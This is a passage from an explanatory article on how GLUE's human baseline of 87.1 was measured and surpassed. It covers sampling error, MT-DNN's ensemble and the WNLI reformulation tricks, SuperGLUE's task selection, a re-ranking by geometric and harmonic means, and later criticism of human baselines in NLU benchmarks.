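A later Microsoft benchmark, *CLUES* (Mukherjee, Liu and colleagues, 2021), compared people and models on more equal terms. It gave models 10, 20 or 30 labelled examples of each task and tested them on the same examples as people. Two of the six tasks, SST-2 and MNLI, came from GLUE. People did well with a few examples, or even with only a description of the task, while the models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-3, were far behind on most tasks. The same kinds of models could match people when given large amounts of labelled data. This supports Nangia and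 Bowman's conclusion that language models of that period needed many more labelled examples than people did.

### A group's score and an individual's

In one respect, 87.1 is generous to people, because it is the score of a five-person vote. The linguistics students in Warstadt and colleagues' study averaged 69.7 on CoLA individually and scored 71.3 as a group, with accuracy of 86.1% and 87% respectively. On 200 unfiltered sentences from *JCoLA*, individual annotators agreed with the labels 75.9% of the time, and the majority vote did so 79.5% of the time.

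Nangia and Bowman do not report individual scores, so the size of the effect on GLUE is unknown. If it was similar, a typical worker answering alone would have scored a few points below 87.1. So 87.1 can be too low for a well-trained group and still too high for one ordinary worker. A system that scores 86 may well have matched most members of the group, even though it falls short of the group's score.

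### Sampling error

Nangia and Bowman give no margins of error, but for most tasks their figures are enough to calculate one. On RTE, people were right on 93.6% of 500 examples. The standard error is

√(0.936 × 0.064 / 500) ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 percentage points. A range of two standard errors on either side, which would contain the true value about 95% of the time, runs from roughly 91.4 to 95.8. The best system on RTE in May 2020 scored 91.7, according to Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, and so was already inside that range.

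Card and colleagues estimated that two systems must differ by 1.23 points on RTE, which has 3,000 test examples, and by 5.26 points on WNLI before a statistical test is likely to detect the difference. These estimates assume that both systems answer the whole test set. People answered only a sixth of the RTE examples, so comparing people with a machine on that task is less precise.

WNLI is a special case because the workers labelled all but two of its test examples. If they had labelled those two as well, their score would have been between 94.6 and 95.9, so the published 95.9 is almost exact for that test set. It has a standard error of about 1.7 points as an estimate of how people would score on new sentences of the same kind.

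The standard error of the overall GLUE score is roughly 0.6 points, which gives a range of about 86 to 88. CoLA and QQP contribute most of that error because their metrics, Matthews correlation and F1, vary more from sample to sample than accuracy does. The range accounts only for the choice of examples. Different workers, or better instructions for QQP, could have moved the score further.

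## How models passed 87.1 and how later studies judged the comparison

The human baseline led GLUE's leaderboard for about four months. In June 2019 Microsoft submitted a new version of MT-DNN that scored 87.6, half a point more than the crowdworkers. Synced's report, *Microsoft MT-DNN Surpasses Human Baselines on GLUE Benchmark Score*, misprints the human score as 85.1.

The new entry was an ensemble that combined the predictions of several trained models, much as the human score combined five workers' votes. It scored 3.7 points higher than MT-DNN had in May, and 2.7 of those points came from WNLI, where the score rose from 65.1 to 89.0. With the May WNLI score, it would have scored 84.9 overall.

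The June result's half-point lead was smaller than the sampling error in the human score, so it was closer to a tie than a win. By early July, XLNet, a model from Carnegie Mellon University and Google, had reached 88.4. It beat the human score on four of the nine tasks, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced GLUE's successor.

XLNet learned to predict the words of a text in many different orders, not only from left to right. Yang, Dai and colleagues (*XLNet*, 2019) trained it on about 33 billion word pieces, compared with about 4 billion in BERT's two sources, counted the same way. By late October an XLNet ensemble scored well above people on CoLA, MRPC, QQP and QNLI, and about the same as them on STS-B. People still scored higher on the other four tasks. The table includes RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more pretraining data.

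| Task | People | MT-DNN | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 96.5 | 96.7 | 97.1 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 87.65 | 90.5 | 90.9 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 92.5 |

Three of these four are inference tasks, so models passed the human average while still behind on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

### How researchers raised the WNLI score

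In May 2019, Kocijan, Creţu and colleagues reported the first result above 65.1 on WNLI in *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for the Winograd Schema Challenge*. They changed the form of the question and the training data.

In a WNLI pair, the second sentence repeats part of the first with a noun in place of the pronoun. A program can therefore recover the original puzzle by comparing the two sentences. From "Maria lent Joan an umbrella because she had forgotten hers" and "Joan had forgotten hers", it identifies "she" as the pronoun and "Joan" as the proposed answer. It treats the other nouns in the first sentence as alternative answers. BERT then calculates how probable each noun is in place of the pronoun, and the system answers "entailment" if the proposed noun is the most probable. During pretraining, BERT learned to fill gaps, so this form suits it much better than a yes-or-no question about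 two sentences.

For training, Kocijan and colleagues used 1,322 examples from WSCR, an older and easier collection of pronoun puzzles, and 2.4 million examples they generated from Wikipedia. Their program found sentences in which the same noun occurs twice, hid the second occurrence, and used the sentence's other nouns as wrong answers. In the invented sentence "The museum bought the painting after the museum had raised the money", the model would have to fill the gap with either "museum" or "painting". The researchers checked 200 of the generated examples by hand and judged 45.5% easy, 45% hard and 8.5% impossible to answer from the sentence; the rest were parsing errors.

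If c₁ is the right noun, c₂ a wrong one and s the sentence with the gap, training minimises

L = −log P(c₁|s) + α · max(0, log P(c₂|s) − log P(c₁|s) + β).

The first term rewards the model for making the right noun probable. The second adds a penalty, scaled by α, unless the right noun scores at least β higher than the wrong one.

The new form alone gave BERT 65.8% on WNLI, hardly better than always answering "not entailment". Training on WSCR raised this to 71.9%, and training on the Wikipedia sentences before WSCR raised it to 74.7%. The second gain is only four more correct answers on 146 test pairs, so it is weak evidence that the Wikipedia sentences helped.

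Kocijan and colleagues did not train on WNLI's own 634 examples. Wang and colleagues note that the same first sentence often appears in both WNLI's training and development sets, with a different second sentence and the opposite answer. A model that memorises the training set will therefore get many development examples wrong, which probably explains why some of GLUE's first baselines scored far below 50%.

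Microsoft's 89.0 came from a different system, which *A Hybrid Neural Network Model for Commonsense Reasoning* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2019) described in July. The system kept the gap-filling method and averaged its score with a second one, which measures how well each candidate noun matches the pronoun in its context. The team trained it on WSCR but not on the generated Wikipedia sentences. Wang and colleagues credited the progress on WNLI to a scheme for generating extra data, but that explanation fits Kocijan and colleagues' work better than Microsoft's.

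A single model of this kind scored 83.6. A majority vote over its predictions from each of the last six rounds of training scored 89.0. The difference is eight test pairs, or 0.6 points of the GLUE score. Without the vote, MT-DNN would have scored 87.0 in June, just below the human baseline.

He and colleagues also made the task easier by merging pairs into a single question. In their example, three WNLI pairs share a first sentence about a cookstove, a kitchen and lamplight, and each proposes a different noun for the same pronoun, so the merged question has three candidates. A system that can use the fact that only one of them is right has an advantage over crowdworkers who judge each pair separately. SuperGLUE's rules later banned systems that share information between test examples.

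In *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied a similar jump on SuperGLUE's version of the task, where the best accuracy had risen from chance to 89%. They found that presenting the task as multiple choice by itself added 2 to 6 points, and they suspected that much of the jump came from changes in how the task was presented, not from better reasoning.

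Researchers reached 89.0 by adding other examples and rewriting the question, not by building a model that could learn the task from 634 examples. The rise therefore did not refute Nangia and Bowman's view that neural networks were weak at such tasks.

### What GLUE's creators changed in SuperGLUE

Wang and colleagues concluded that GLUE could no longer measure progress, but they did not think models had mastered English. Their main evidence that models hadn't was GLUE's diagnostic set, on which the best model's correlation had risen from 0.28 to 0.42 while experts had averaged 0.80. Models had improved on double negation but still did badly on other phenomena, including sentences with "or".

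Two of SuperGLUE's eight tasks come from GLUE: RTE and a rewritten version of the Winograd task in which the training and test sets share no sentences. The team chose the other six from about 30 proposals, and this time they measured human performance before choosing. They dropped tasks that were too hard for people without long training and tasks on which BERT already came close to the human score or beat it. They left out PAWS-Wiki, a paraphrase task, because BERT's accuracy was 91.9% and their crowdworkers' was 84%.

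The resulting human score was 89.8, against 71.5 for the best BERT baseline. Some of that gap comes from the selection. If GLUE's creators had applied the same rule and dropped MRPC, QQP and QNLI, the human lead over BERT would have been 12.5 points instead of 6.6, with no change in the workers' answers. Selecting tasks this way leaves more room for progress, but the initial gap overstates how far models were behind people on language tasks in general.

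The team also prepared its workers better. Workers saw up to 30 training examples instead of 20 and had to score at least the median of all trainees instead of a fixed 65%. A median rule removes up to half of the trainees, so the human score comes from a more selected group than GLUE's. Workers earned an average of $23.75 an hour.

But Wang and colleagues used smaller samples, with only 100 test examples for most of the tasks on which they measured human performance themselves, although they covered the whole Winograd test set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, people scored 89.0, with a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 1.4 if the sample had been 500 examples, as in GLUE. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible cause or effect of an event, people got all 100 right, but a group with a true accuracy of 97% would do that about one time in 20.

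The SuperGLUE team measured only some of the human scores itself. It reused Nangia and Bowman's 93.6 for RTE and took the scores for three other tasks from the papers that introduced those tasks. The human scores were therefore measured less uniformly than in Nangia and Bowman's 2019 study.

People outscored models on SuperGLUE for only a little longer than they had on GLUE. By May 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa, at 90.3, and a Google system, at 90.2, had both passed the human baseline.

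### A re-ranking that put people first

Those 2021 figures come from *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, in which Shavrina and Malykh (2021) argued that the plain average is the wrong way to combine such different scores. They recalculated several leaderboards using the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores, and the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The harmonic mean falls sharply when any one score is low.

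On GLUE, the human entry stood 16th by the plain average in May 2021. Shavrina and Malykh put it first by both of the other means:

| Entry | Plain average | Geometric mean, published | Harmonic mean, published | Geometric mean, same ten scores | Harmonic mean, same ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.1 | 86.9 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 86.2 |
| DeBERTa | 90.8 | 86.25 | 84.8 | 90.5 | 90.2 |

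The published result is odd because switching to a harmonic mean should have lowered the human average more than DeBERTa's. Low scores pull down a harmonic mean more than an arithmetic one, and the two lowest scores were human, 66.4 on CoLA and 69.95 on QQP. DeBERTa's lowest task score was 71.5.

This is because the two rows contain different numbers of scores. The human means can be reproduced exactly from ten scores, which cover the nine tasks with the two sections of MNLI counted separately. DeBERTa's published means are possible only with an eleventh score of about 53. This is almost certainly its result on the diagnostic set, which does not count towards the GLUE score and has no human result. On the same ten scores, shown in the last two columns, DeBERTa leads by about four points on both means.

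Adding the experts' score of 80 on the diagnostic set to the human row would give people and models the same number of scores. People would then lead by 85.6 to 84.8 on the harmonic mean and tie on the geometric mean. But crowdworkers, not experts, produced the 87.1. On SuperGLUE, too, people come first only because Shavrina and Malykh include two diagnostic sets. On the eight main tasks alone, DeBERTa leads people by 89.5 to 88.3 on the harmonic mean.

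Changing how the scores are averaged therefore does not restore the human lead on GLUE's nine tasks. However, Shavrina and Malykh's figures show that models remained weak on the diagnostic set, where DeBERTa scored 53, far below the experts' 80.

### Criticism of human baselines

Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, questioned whether such scores justify calling any system superhuman. They examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD in detail, but they closely checked only one of the tasks behind the 87.1, RTE. Some of their criticisms therefore apply to GLUE's baseline much more than others.

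They object that people and systems answered different test sets. This is true of every GLUE task except WNLI, and on QQP people labelled only about one pair in 800. However, the samples were random, so their small size makes the human scores less precise but does not favour machines.

The criticism of labels is more serious. Tedeschi and colleagues list wrong or doubtful labels from five SuperGLUE tasks, including RTE. The RTE example pairs a sentence about the small number of women in parliament in most Pacific countries with the claim that women are poorly represented in parliament. The pair is labeled "entailment", but a careful reader could object that the claim is about parliaments in general. As with QQP, a model can learn from the training examples that annotators tended to accept such inferences, while a person who has seen 20 examples mostly cannot.

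Tedeschi and colleagues also found that benchmark creators often don't say who the annotators were. Nangia and Bowman name the platform and describe the training, but the main text of their paper does not give the total number of workers, their nationalities or their first languages. The workers' first languages matter a good deal for CoLA, because workers had to judge whether each sentence came from a native English speaker.

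Other complaints do not apply to the 2019 study. Tedeschi and colleagues criticise benchmarks that mix methods of calculating human scores, but Nangia and Bowman combined answers in the same way on every task except STS-B. They also paid workers far more than the $3.60 an hour paid for one of SuperGLUE's human scores, and they published their instructions.

A system can match people on MNLI's test set with a method that would fail elsewhere. Tedeschi and colleagues cite studies in which BERT reached nearly human accuracy on inference data by relying on cues such as shared words, but fell to chance or below on examples where those cues mislead. In other studies, models that never saw the first sentence still did better on several inference datasets than always guessing the most common answer, partly because annotators had often used negative words to write contradictions. Bowman, one of GLUE's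 creators, raised a related concern in a September 2019 talk, *Task-Independent Language Understanding*. He said that models that pick up social biases from the data will, other things being equal, score higher on GLUE and SuperGLUE.

Tedeschi and colleagues wrote that nobody had compared people and the systems under conditions that could show which were better.

The shortcomings they found were common. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines with a checklist and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Another reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), is for tests of AI models' chemical and biological knowledge, but its questions about human baselines are general enough to apply to GLUE. These questions cover the number of participants, their qualifications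 and recruitment, their scores, any differences between the human and AI tests, and the resources participants could use.

By those criteria, the 2019 study does fairly well. Nangia and Bowman describe recruitment, qualification and scoring, and they disclose the smaller samples and the change to QNLI. In the main text, they omit the total number of workers, any margins of error, and whether workers could look things up. Of these omissions, the margins of error matter most for the events of June 2019, because they would have shown that 87.6 and 87.1 were too close to separate.

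### Later systems and learning from few examples

By 2023 the human entry had dropped to 23rd place on GLUE and 8th on SuperGLUE, according to Tedeschi and colleagues. The best models have passed 87.1, but researchers can still use GLUE to compare small models or training methods, since that requires only a common set of tasks.

Models also caught up on RTE, where people had led XLNet by 5 points in October 2019. Three of the five best SuperGLUE systems that Tedeschi and colleagues list scored above the human score of 93.6, and the highest scored 96.0. On SuperGLUE's two-label version of the diagnostic set, Google's PaLM scored 72.9, below the crowdworkers' 76.6.

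These systems had trained on labelled examples of the tasks, so their scores do not test Nangia and Bowman's other conclusion, that models needed far more examples than people did. ChatGPT, a general-purpose model, provides a better test because it was given no labelled examples of the RTE task. It scored 85.2 on RTE in studies from 2023 that Tedeschi and colleagues cite. In May 2019, when Nangia and Bowman published, BERT scored 70.1 and MT-DNN, the best fine-tuned system at the time, scored 85.1.

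The comparison is approximate, because RTE's data had been public for years and ChatGPT may have seen some of it in training. ChatGPT's results were also uneven, and it scored only 58.0 on COPA, where people scored 100. But the ChatGPT of early 2023 is several generations old, and current models can do better without examples. BERT and its contemporaries needed thousands of labelled examples, a limitation that later models have largely overcome on tasks like RTE.
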